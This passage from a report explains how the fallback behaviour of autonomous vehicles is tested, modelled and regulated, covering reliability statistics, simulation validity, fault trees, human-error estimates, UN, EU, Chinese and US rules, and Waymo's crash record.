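| Failures observed | Demands needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63 million |

A company needs ten times as many demands to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If there are no failures, the rule is *n* ≥ −ln(*α*)/*p*, where *n* is the number of demands, *p* is the rate to be ruled out and *α* is the accepted chance of error. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies this rule to fatal accidents, using an estimate of one per 250 million km for human drivers. Showing a rate at least that low with 95% confidence would take about 750 million km without a fatal accident.

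An assessor can use fewer test demands if she has other good evidence, such as design reviews and earlier tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

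Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the fallback fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. By the formula, about 830 demands without a failure would make her 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if the fallback fails on the next demand, she needs about 4,600 more successes to regain that confidence, even if she assumes that no fallback of this kind can fail less often than 1 time in 100,000. The reduction in testing also depends on her initial 90% confidence, which is a judgement.

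#### What the logs have to record

Salako and Muhammad apply their method to a monitor that either allows the AI controller's plan or intervenes. If a log records only the monitor's total mistakes, four in 50,000 decisions could mean four unnecessary stops or four missed pedestrians.

They found that an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when she tries to be cautious. Missing detail can make her more confident in the same monitor. Under one set of assumptions, she can regain 95% confidence after a single failure if she knows only that the monitor made a mistake, but never if she knows what kind of mistake it was.

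If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. To record whether it was, engineers have to reconstruct what the car and the other road users would have done if the monitor hadn't braked, usually in a simulation.

### Creating demands on purpose

Engineers can cause the demands themselves instead of waiting for 30 million miles of driving. If injecting a fault on a test track and resetting the car takes ten minutes, 3,000 demands take 500 hours. This measures only how often the fallback fails when needed, so the rate of demands still has to come from road data.

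The mix of faults matters as much as their number. Imagine that a fallback fails once in 1,000 injected computer crashes and 50 times in 1,000 injected sensor faults. Its overall failure rate in the tests is 2.6%. But if 99% of real demands are computer crashes, its failure rate on the road is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15%. With the opposite mix on the road, the tests would have been too optimistic. Tsai and Hariri describe each fault in their simulator by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard they expect. A description like this makes it easier to match test faults to real ones.

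Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, want companies to report every success rate with the driving conditions, the fault type, the time allowed, what counts as a failure, the number of tests and a confidence interval. For example, 1,000 successes in 1,000 tests show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 99.7%, not that it is 100%.

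Shinde and colleagues also compare the fallback a system is designed to perform with the one that tests support in a particular place. A car designed to reach the shoulder may only be able to stop in its lane if the shoulder is blocked. They sort fallbacks into four classes, from best to worst. If the fallback supported by tests is one class below the intended one, the company should qualify its claim, test more or exclude those conditions. If the gap is two classes or more, the claim is invalid unless the company changes the design or the conditions.

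#### Testing the parts separately

Testing components is often faster than testing the whole car. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, the engineers estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (tests + 2),

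which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, two or more miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete car would have required about 100,000 successful stops for the same estimate.

This hundredfold saving holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause blinds two sensors together in 1 encounter in 10,000, the car fails about ten times as often as estimated, yet there is a 90% chance that this won't happen in 1,000 encounters. Engineers have to look for shared causes separately and can include them in the estimate with a method such as the beta-factor model.

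Werling and colleagues also describe re-enacting a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track. They choose the speeds, angles and positions at random from distributions based on data from customers' cars, so that common situations appear more often than unusual ones. A company learns much more this way than by repeating one convenient scenario 1,000 times.

### When is a simulation credible?

Engineers can simulate millions of demands on a computer and concentrate on the dangerous ones. If one emergency stop in 1,000 happens on ice, they can put half the simulated stops on ice and count each failure there as 0.002 of a failure (0.001/0.5). Each failure on other roads counts as about 2 failures (0.999/0.5). This technique, called importance sampling, gives a good estimate of the failure rate on icy roads without distorting the overall estimate.

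Running more simulated stops doesn't help if the simulator models ice inaccurately. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that a simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, while one that produces unrealistic failures leads engineers to look for faults the real car doesn't have. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Almost all reported some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

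The best way to check a simulator used to test a fallback is to run the same cases in the simulator and on a track, then compare the failures. Average agreement can be misleading. If a real car fails 10 of 1,000 tests, a simulator in which it passes all 1,000 agrees with the track results 99% of the time but misses every failure.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with three substitutes: pure software simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual environment, and mixed reality, which adds virtual obstacles to real sensor data. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures from real driving. Pure simulation had idealised vehicle dynamics, and the real vehicle in a virtual environment had unrealistic sensor data.

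Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the evidence has to match the particular claim, so using realistic images or recorded traffic is not enough. A simulator with excellent camera images but the wrong tyre grip might be suitable for testing whether a car detects a pedestrian, but not whether it can stop in time. Shinde and colleagues add that the tests should not share assumptions with the main driving software. If engineers train a fallback in a simulator that underestimates braking distances and then test it in the same one, it will pass because the test contains the same error.

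### A fault tree for a lost connection

Consider a remotely driven car that brakes to a stop when its connection drops. A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to prevent, here that the car does not stop, and works backwards through its causes. Causes joined by an OR gate can each produce the event alone, while causes joined by an AND gate must all occur. With assumed probabilities per lost connection, any of these would keep the car moving:

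- The car does not detect the loss: 1 in 10,000.
- The stopping software fails: 2 in 10,000.
- Both brake circuits fail, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000: 1 in 1,000,000 if they fail independently.

The probabilities are small, so adding them approximates the OR gate well. The car fails to stop about 3 times in 10,000. If a single power fault also disables both brake circuits 1 time in 10,000, the total rises to about 4 in 10,000.

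A fault tree shows where improvement would help most, in this case the stopping software. Its result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes its probabilities from experiments under normal conditions, but components may fail more often in the conditions that lead to an emergency.

### STPA: accidents with nothing broken

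The tree above also omits the danger that the car may detect the lost connection, brake correctly and be hit from behind. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that choosing a fallback that can't handle foreseeable traffic is a flaw in the specification. If one stop in 200 led to a rear-end collision, there would be 50 collisions per 10,000 lost connections, compared with 3 cases in which the car failed to stop.

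Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangers like this one. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises its four steps. Engineers define which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. They check every control action for four kinds of error, and can treat people and software alike:

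| Error | Car's automatic braking | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Action missing | The video freezes, but the car still receives a signal and does not brake | Does not notice that the video has frozen |
| Action itself unsafe | Brakes hard with a truck close behind | Drives off with a pedestrian in front of the car |
| Wrong time or order | Follows old steering commands for two seconds before braking | Starts steering before the picture is up to date |
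| Too long or too short | Releases the brakes on a hill once the car has stopped | Keeps accelerating after the car has warned of a weak connection |

Few of these errors require a broken part. The list can lead directly to design changes, such as having the car check the traffic behind it before choosing how hard to brake, or not letting it move until the driver's picture is current.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it cannot establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also depends on the analysts thinking of the right situations. Engineers can use it to find the dangers, then use fault trees, tests or simulation to estimate how likely the important ones are.

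### Putting a number on human error

After the car stops and the connection returns, the remote driver has to check the car's surroundings before moving it. To include this check in the calculation, engineers need the probability that the driver gets it wrong.

One way to estimate it is HEART, a method from the British nuclear industry. It starts with a typical error rate for the kind of task, such as 0.003 for changing a system's state by following a procedure with some checking. The assessor then increases this rate for difficult conditions. An unfamiliar situation can multiply it by up to 17, and a shortage of time by up to 11. She decides how much of each effect applies:

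- If half of each applies, the multipliers are 9 and 6, and the error probability is 0.003 × 9 × 6 ≈ 0.16.
- If a fifth of each applies, they are 4.2 and 3, and the result is about 0.04.

Two competent assessors could therefore produce estimates for the same driver that differ by a factor of four. Even the lower estimate is more than 100 times the probability that the equipment fails to stop the car. A better way of checking around the car might reduce the overall risk considerably, while measuring the brake circuits more precisely would hardly change it.

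Car makers often use broad classes instead. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard's "controllability" by how likely drivers are to avoid harm. In one class, between 90% and 99% of drivers can avoid it, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Shinde and colleagues note that this rating assumes an attentive driver. For driverless cars, they would replace the driver's chance of avoiding harm with the fallback's.

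Experiments give better numbers, but they can underestimate how often people fail in practice. Drivers in a simulator missed 15% of silent failures, and the figure is probably higher in everyday driving. A person's error rate also changes with fatigue, workload and trust in the system, but a test usually measures it under only a few conditions.

Unannounced drills can be closer to normal work. If a company gives each of 200 remote agents one staged question a week, it collects 3,000 answers in 15 weeks. The same people answer repeatedly and may share a misunderstanding from their training, so the answers are not independent trials. Staff may also learn to recognise a drill.

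A person can also fail for the same reason as the automation, so engineers should not treat the two as independent. Fog that hides a pedestrian from an automatic braking system, for example, may also hide her from the driver. Suppose the braking fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the driver catches 90% of those failures, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If he catches only 30%, because he often cannot see the hazard either, the rate is 7 in 10,000.

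### How Waymo judges the remaining risk

Favaro (2026), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, lists twelve criteria for deciding whether a new version of an automated driving system is ready for the road. They are based on Waymo's own process. A preprint by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) explains them in more detail. Several correspond to parts of the risk formula:

- *System safety* covers how likely hardware, software and operational hazards are and how much harm they could do.
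- *Predicted collision risk* compares expected collisions per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark.
- *Impeded progress* covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve. It considers how long they last, whether they happen near fast roads, how much they delay others and how many collisions they are likely to cause.
- *Field safety* covers new risks that appear in service, and can lead Waymo to suspend all or part of it.

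The criterion for impeded progress is especially relevant to fallbacks because it counts the harm from stopping, not just from failing to stop.

Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one number. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total is "not currently achievable" for such different sources of harm, so senior staff weigh the results together. That seems reasonable, since a total based partly on guesses would look more precise than it was. But the paper omits the numerical targets for the individual criteria, so outsiders can't check whether a version met them. Outsiders also can't tell whether Waymo's predictions had included anything like the closed freeway lanes its cars later entered.

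Waymo can also limit the risk of a new version by introducing it gradually and capping the fleet's mileage. A cap reduces the expected number of injuries, though not the risk per mile. At the injury rate in the opening example, a fleet limited to 10 million miles would cause 0.1 injuries on average, or 1 if the true rate were ten times higher.

### Risk limits in driving decisions

Engineers can also use the risk formula in reverse to calculate how often the car may fail in a dangerous situation, if they decide how much harm is acceptable and know how often the situation occurs. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes this as part of the concept of precautionary safety. Suppose the limit for one type of accident is one serious injury per 100 million hours. If pedestrians step out in front of the car once every 1,000 hours in a city,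 the car may seriously injure someone in at most 1 in 100,000 of these events. If they do so only once every 100,000 hours on a highway, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

The car can meet these limits by changing how it drives. It might slow down beside parked cars in the city, where a pedestrian is more likely to appear, and drive faster on the highway. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) generalise the concept in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, so that the car can adjust its limits as it drives, based on its own abilities, the conditions and the likely behaviour of others. Their simulated case study combines a jaywalking pedestrian with a vehicle following behind, so the car has to consider the risks of hitting the pedestrian and of being hit from behind. They report a safety benefit from using separate limits for several levels of injury.

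This approach reduces the need for fallbacks, because a car that slows down early needs fewer emergency stops. Its weakness is that the limits depend on statistics about how often dangerous events happen. If a street festival makes pedestrians ten times more likely to step out, a car that still uses the normal figure will exceed its limit tenfold.

Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of harm. UN and EU rules both use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), but only the EU rules tie the criteria to the conditions in which each system operates. The baseline should match those conditions, because a car that drives only in slow traffic jams could easily beat an average that includes drunk drivers on country roads at night.

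### Demands that arrive together

The basic formula uses an average rate of demands, which is misleading when many cars need help at once. Suppose a remote centre fails on 1 request in 1,000 on normal days but on 1 in 10 during a citywide emergency. If 1% of requests come during emergencies, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002,

twice the normal rate, and half of all failures are concentrated in a few hours. Tests with one car at a time would miss this. After the San Francisco blackout, for example, a company could not have treated thousands of requests from the same evening as thousands of independent tests.

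Clustering also weakens the 3,000-demand calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that if an assessor doubts that tests are independent, her confidence can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests resemble one another, so each success makes another more likely. Spreading tests over different days, places and causes makes reliability a more convincing explanation.

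### Conditions that affect both the demand and the fallback

Rain can make a car need its fallback more often and make the fallback more likely to fail. Werling and colleagues explain that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Treating the need for the fallback and its failure as independent therefore underestimates the risk.

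Imagine that 10% of a robotaxi's miles are in rain, but half its demands happen there. Its fallback fails on 1 demand in 10,000 in dry weather and 1 in 100 in rain. If engineers divide their tests between dry and wet weather in proportion to the miles driven, they will measure a failure rate of

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011.

On the road, where half the demands come in rain, the rate is

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0051.

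With the other figures from the opening example, the car causes about one injury per 20 million miles, although the estimate from the tests was one per 92 million. Engineers can avoid this mistake by calculating the risk separately for each condition and adding the results. This requires enough test data for each condition, and there may be almost none for rare combinations such as heavy rain at night in a work zone.

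### Updates that make old evidence stale

The fleet of 3,000 cars described earlier drives about 13.5 million miles a month, so it needs more than two months to collect 30 million miles. If every update reset the count to zero, a company that updates its software monthly could never show by driving alone that its fallback fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

Discarding all the evidence from before a change would usually be too strict, but keeping all of it would be too generous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an assessor needs less new evidence the more justified confidence she has that the system is no worse than before. The method also applies when the software stays the same but its surroundings change, such as when a fleet tested in autumn and winter keeps operating in spring and summer.

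The assumption that a new version is no worse than the old one is easier to defend for some changes than for others. If engineers correct one entry in a map, the car's braking system should work as before. If they retrain the network that detects obstacles, it may get worse at recognising cyclists even if its average score improves. The company can repeat its fault injections and simulations for each new version within days, but a simulator that matched the old version may not reproduce the new version's mistakes.

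## Approval before deployment and monitoring in service

In the EU and Japan, a government authority decides before a vehicle goes on sale whether the evidence for its fallback is good enough to put it on the road. In the United States, manufacturers mostly decide for themselves, and the federal regulator can step in afterwards, for example with a recall. The UN's new rules for automated driving are meant to work under both systems.

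### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two regulations on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar requirements and also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States.

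Adoption did not make either text binding on manufacturers. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Regulation 185 takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although Connected Automated Driving had expected the rules to be in force by about August 2026. The global regulation applies to manufacturers only through national law. Under NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory should start incorporating all or part of it, and has to give its reasons in writing if it cannot.

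UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary from the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists four things that manufacturers must provide. For a car that should pull over when its main computer fails, they might look like this:

- *Safety management system.* The company shows how it finds hazards and controls changes. If a supplier alters the brake software, someone has to be responsible for repeating the fallback tests.
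- *Testing.* The company tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It might simulate a million computer failures, inject a few thousand on a track, and use road driving to learn how often real ones happen.
- *Safety case.* The company argues from this evidence that the car is safe enough, and explains why anyone should believe the simulator.
- *Monitoring and reporting.* Once the cars are in service, the company tracks failures and reports certain kinds to the authority.

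The rules set no limit on how often the pull-over manoeuvre may fail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's review of the draft, quotes general requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft has no quantitative ones. The overall standard is a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that manufacturers should explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and that no single method is best.

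UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This deliberate choice has a clear advantage, because a manufacturer could tune its car to pass a fixed set of tests and learn little about how it behaves in other situations. But it also leaves a lot to each authority's judgement. Countries that apply Regulation 185 accept one another's approvals, so a car that one authority approves on a weak safety case could be on the road in all of them.

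Britain has found gaps between what the rules require and what authorities have to check. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents from the UN working groups, describes a British paper that lists requirements with no matching assessment, and vice versa.

### Systems with and without a fallback user

The UN rules divide automated driving features into those that rely on a fallback user and those that do not, which roughly matches SAE Levels 3 and 4. Both kinds must be able to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objects to a draft explanation that implied a lower standard for one kind, and states that both must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the ODD. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to delete another explanation, acknowledges that the drafting group had not fully explored how the fallbacks of the two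 kinds might differ.

The older UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, is narrower and more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-like roads, with a driver ready to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. It then aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, a ten-second wait followed by braking at 4 m/s² takes about 19 seconds and covers about 524 metres. The system has to keep steering throughout, so this is in effect a fail-operational requirement.

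The new rules leave more room for interpretation. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. A car would have to bring itself to a stop if there was too little time for a handover, or if the user was not "suitably engaged" when the handover time ran out. The user would have to be able to operate the controls, look at the relevant parts of the road and have responded appropriately. These criteria would replace the test of touching the steering wheel. The car would also stop any film or game it was offering. These changes fit well with the simulator evidence that drivers can have their hands on the wheel long before they understand the scene.

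### A bad stop that needs no report

The UN rules require manufacturers to report when an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that this does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. Manufacturers also do not have to report under this heading if the car reaches the condition but comes into conflict with other traffic during it.

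In July, the drafting group removed references to the chosen stop location from its guidance on this duty. It added a different example of a failure, in which the ADS does not move to a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. Three hypothetical cars show how this would work:

- The first loses its computer, fails to brake and rolls into a barrier. The manufacturer has to report a failure to reach the condition.
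- The second should pull onto the shoulder, according to its safety case, but stops in the middle lane. This probably needs a report too.
- The third stops in the same lane, and its safety case says that it will. It has done what its maker described, so this duty does not seem to apply.

A company that promises less may therefore have less to report. A collision with the third car would presumably trigger a separate report, but two hours of blocked traffic might not.

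A pattern of bad stops could still be reportable as an "unreasonable risk", but the threshold is a matter of judgement. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that performance problems qualify only if their frequency and severity make the risk unreasonable.

Companies can report a stop's coordinates, the speed limit and how long the car stood there without having to define "unsafe", and the authority could then decide for itself whether the stop was unsafe. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving stop locations out if companies must make that judgement. Without an agreed definition, one company might report every stop in a lane and another none, and the reports would reflect the companies' legal interpretations more than their cars' behaviour.

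The group agreed to return to cases in which a car's stopping position may have contributed to a collision. Canada has proposed that manufacturers list the possible positions, such as in a lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, and that the ADS be required to select one and try to reach it. Britain has asked how to assess the risk of a stop and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. Changes to the regulations may take years, because the working group's deadline for its final drafts is January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance could be adopted sooner, possibly in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

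### European rules for the stop and what follows

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gave the EU its own rules for driverless vehicles that operate in a set area or on a set route, and for automated parking. A vehicle that cannot continue must stop in the "safest possible place", taking traffic and the road into account, and should brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe.

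This comes closer to a rule about where a car should stop than anything in the UN reporting duty. But it shares the weakness Bryant Walker Smith found in the SAE definition, because a car that can only brake in its lane may comply by stopping there.

After a collision, the vehicle may not resume normal operation until self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that it is safe. This rule might not have prevented the Cruise dragging, because the car was trying to pull over rather than resume its trip, and the regulation requires a vehicle to stop after an accident and aim for a minimal risk condition.

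A remote operator may ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby, at up to 6 km/h. This is useful for clearing a junction, but on an elevated road, a vehicle 500 metres from an exit would take five minutes to reach it at that speed, with traffic coming up behind.

The regulation also requires vehicles to record the start of each minimal risk manoeuvre, the moment the vehicle reaches its stopped state, and every exchange with a remote operator. Each entry includes the vehicle's position and a time accurate to one second. An authority with access to these records could calculate how long a manoeuvre took, map where it ended and measure how quickly the operator replied.

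Rules for leaving the stopped state are much less detailed. *Automated vehicles* lists nearly 30 reasons a car might have stopped, from flash ice to a passenger grabbing the controls, and argues that the right next step depends on the reason. The EU lets a vehicle leave the stopped state after self-checks, while the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement. The paper reports finding no instructions for removing a defective vehicle from the road, and none for a vehicle that can still drive but has lost a component such as one of its two power supplies. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a vehicle whose ADS cannot do so itself.

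The EU has limited the possible harm by capping registrations of each vehicle type at 1,500 a year under its small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift that cap with automated valet parking, where the top speed is 30 km/h. It makes sense to begin there, because a car that stops unexpectedly in a car park endangers few people.

### China's rule for a lost connection

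China is preparing a mandatory national standard for the safety of automated driving systems. Its representative told a UN working group in January that the national rules would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

On 16 June 2026, officials completed the approval draft, the last stage before the government issues a standard. According to FintecDaily, the draft requires the vehicle to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and bars the manufacturer from leaving these situations to remote staff.

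The UN rules seem less explicit on this point. Britain has suggested that the next phase of work could add requirements for how an ADS performs when it expects remote support and does not get it.

The effect of the Chinese rule will depend on what counts as reasonable. If Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost their connection, they handled the loss without waiting for remote staff. A car could meet the rule by stopping in the middle lane of a ring road, unless the authority requires it to drive to the next exit.

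### Federal and Californian rules

The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing safety standards, none of which tests whether a car can bring itself to a safe stop. NHTSA is adapting these standards to cars without manual controls. Its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), for example, would exempt such cars from part of a standard on gear selection. This would remove an obstacle for manufacturers but would not require fallbacks.

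NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026 that will last at least a year. The proposed chapters include remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders, behaviour after a crash and safety cases. These topics closely match the failures of the past few years, but a company could ignore the guidance without breaking a rule. The agency's power comes mainly after deployment, when it can demand crash reports, investigate and press for a recall.

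In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV before it can run driverless cars, and another from the utilities regulator before it can carry paying passengers. Among other things, it must have a communication link to its cars and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with them. The DMV can suspend a permit or restrict it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

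| Rules | What they require of the fallback |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | At least ten seconds for the driver to respond, then an automatic stop |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | A mitigated risk condition, supported by a safety case |
| EU regulation of 2022 | A stop in the "safest possible place" |
| China's approval draft | An onboard response when the link or remote help fails |
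| US federal standards | Nothing specific |
| California | A permit, which the DMV can restrict or suspend |

### Waymo's crash record

Evidence gathered in service can make up for some of what regulators do not test before deployment. Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless operation in the United States. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

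Waymo compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. Its own crash counts come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them. The human figures come mainly from police records for the areas where Waymo operates, adjusted upward to account for crashes not reported to police.

That increase has a modest effect on the result. US government researchers have estimated that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes. If Waymo's benchmark includes a correction of that size, removing it would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74% (1 − 0.18/0.68), which is still a large advantage for the company.

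The choice of human driver used for comparison matters more. The average crash rate from police records includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the UN's competent and careful driver would presumably crash less often. Waymo's comparison fairly estimates what happens if its cars replace typical driving, but it does not establish that they meet the UN's stricter standard.

Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so typical driving would produce only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and perhaps fewer on city streets. Koopman has long warned against making claims about fatal crashes from so few expected deaths. One bad accident, such as a collision with a full minibus, could change the result completely.

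None of this undermines the main finding about injuries, which is hard to explain by chance or by the details of the method.

### Blocked roads and mass failures

A low injury rate can hide a poor fallback. During the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, but the company's crash rate does not include that delay, whatever happened to the patient. It also leaves out the times in the autumn when Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes, because no collisions were reported. A driver who crashes into the end of a long traffic jam may never learn that a robotaxi caused the jam, so that crash may not be counted either.

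Mass failures are also hard to see in the statistics, but for a different reason. One could make an evening very dangerous for a city and still add too few crashes to change the company's overall rate much. Suppose human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction leaves about 194. Now suppose 100 of the cars stop on an elevated road for two hours, as in the earlier example, and cause 2.4 collisions on average. Even if every collision injured somebody, the reduction would only fall to 81.8%.

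Regulators are looking for indicators that warn of danger before people are hurt. The European Commission tested several on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both detect risky driving well, but they describe a car closing on something, so they would not flag a robotaxi stopped alone in the middle of a junction.

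In Europe, safety assessment of automated vehicles in use is still at an early stage. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### Measuring the fallback itself

Fallback performance needs its own measures. Shinde and colleagues propose recording, each time the fallback is needed, how long the system took to detect the problem, start the fallback and bring the car to its final state, and where the car stopped. They would compare the total time with the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long the car has before a failure becomes critical. If that interval is four seconds, and detecting the failure and starting the fallback take one second each, the manoeuvre has to make the situation safe within the remaining two.

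Those figures describe a single car, but the effect on a city also depends on how long the car is stopped and how many others stop with it. Two hypothetical fleets each drive 10 million miles a month. The first has 200 stops in traffic lanes, averaging three minutes each, for a total of 600 minutes. The second has only 20 such stops, but one evening 100 of its cars fail together and block lanes for 90 minutes each. Its total is 9,060 minutes, about 15 times as high, although a simple count of incidents could make it look like the better fleet.

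The table lists measures that would reveal such differences, and what the public can find out about each.

| Measure | What it would reveal | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback demands per million miles | How heavily the system relies on its fallback | Seven US companies refused to say how often their vehicles need remote help |
| Share of demands that end in the intended kind of stop | Cars that block a lane when they should reach the shoulder | Apparently no regular figures |
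| Minutes stopped in a traffic lane per million miles | Blocked roads | Occasional counts of stalled cars, such as San Francisco's after the blackout |
| Delay to emergency vehicles | Harm without a collision | Individual cases from city agencies |
| Slowest 1% of remote answers | Overloaded staff | Waymo has given only an average, "a matter of seconds" |
| Largest number of cars stopped at once | Common-cause failures | Police statements and news reports |

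Companies probably have most of this data already. Waymo, for example, needs some of it for its internal criterion on impeded progress. In 2025, California's DMV proposed that companies report vehicles that become immobilised on the road, and those reports would be a good basis for the third measure.

A company's logs are not enough to show whether its stopped cars delay emergency vehicles. A car can record that it stood in a junction for six minutes without detecting that an ambulance was stuck two streets away, so a city would have to compare the times and places of the stops with its own dispatch records.
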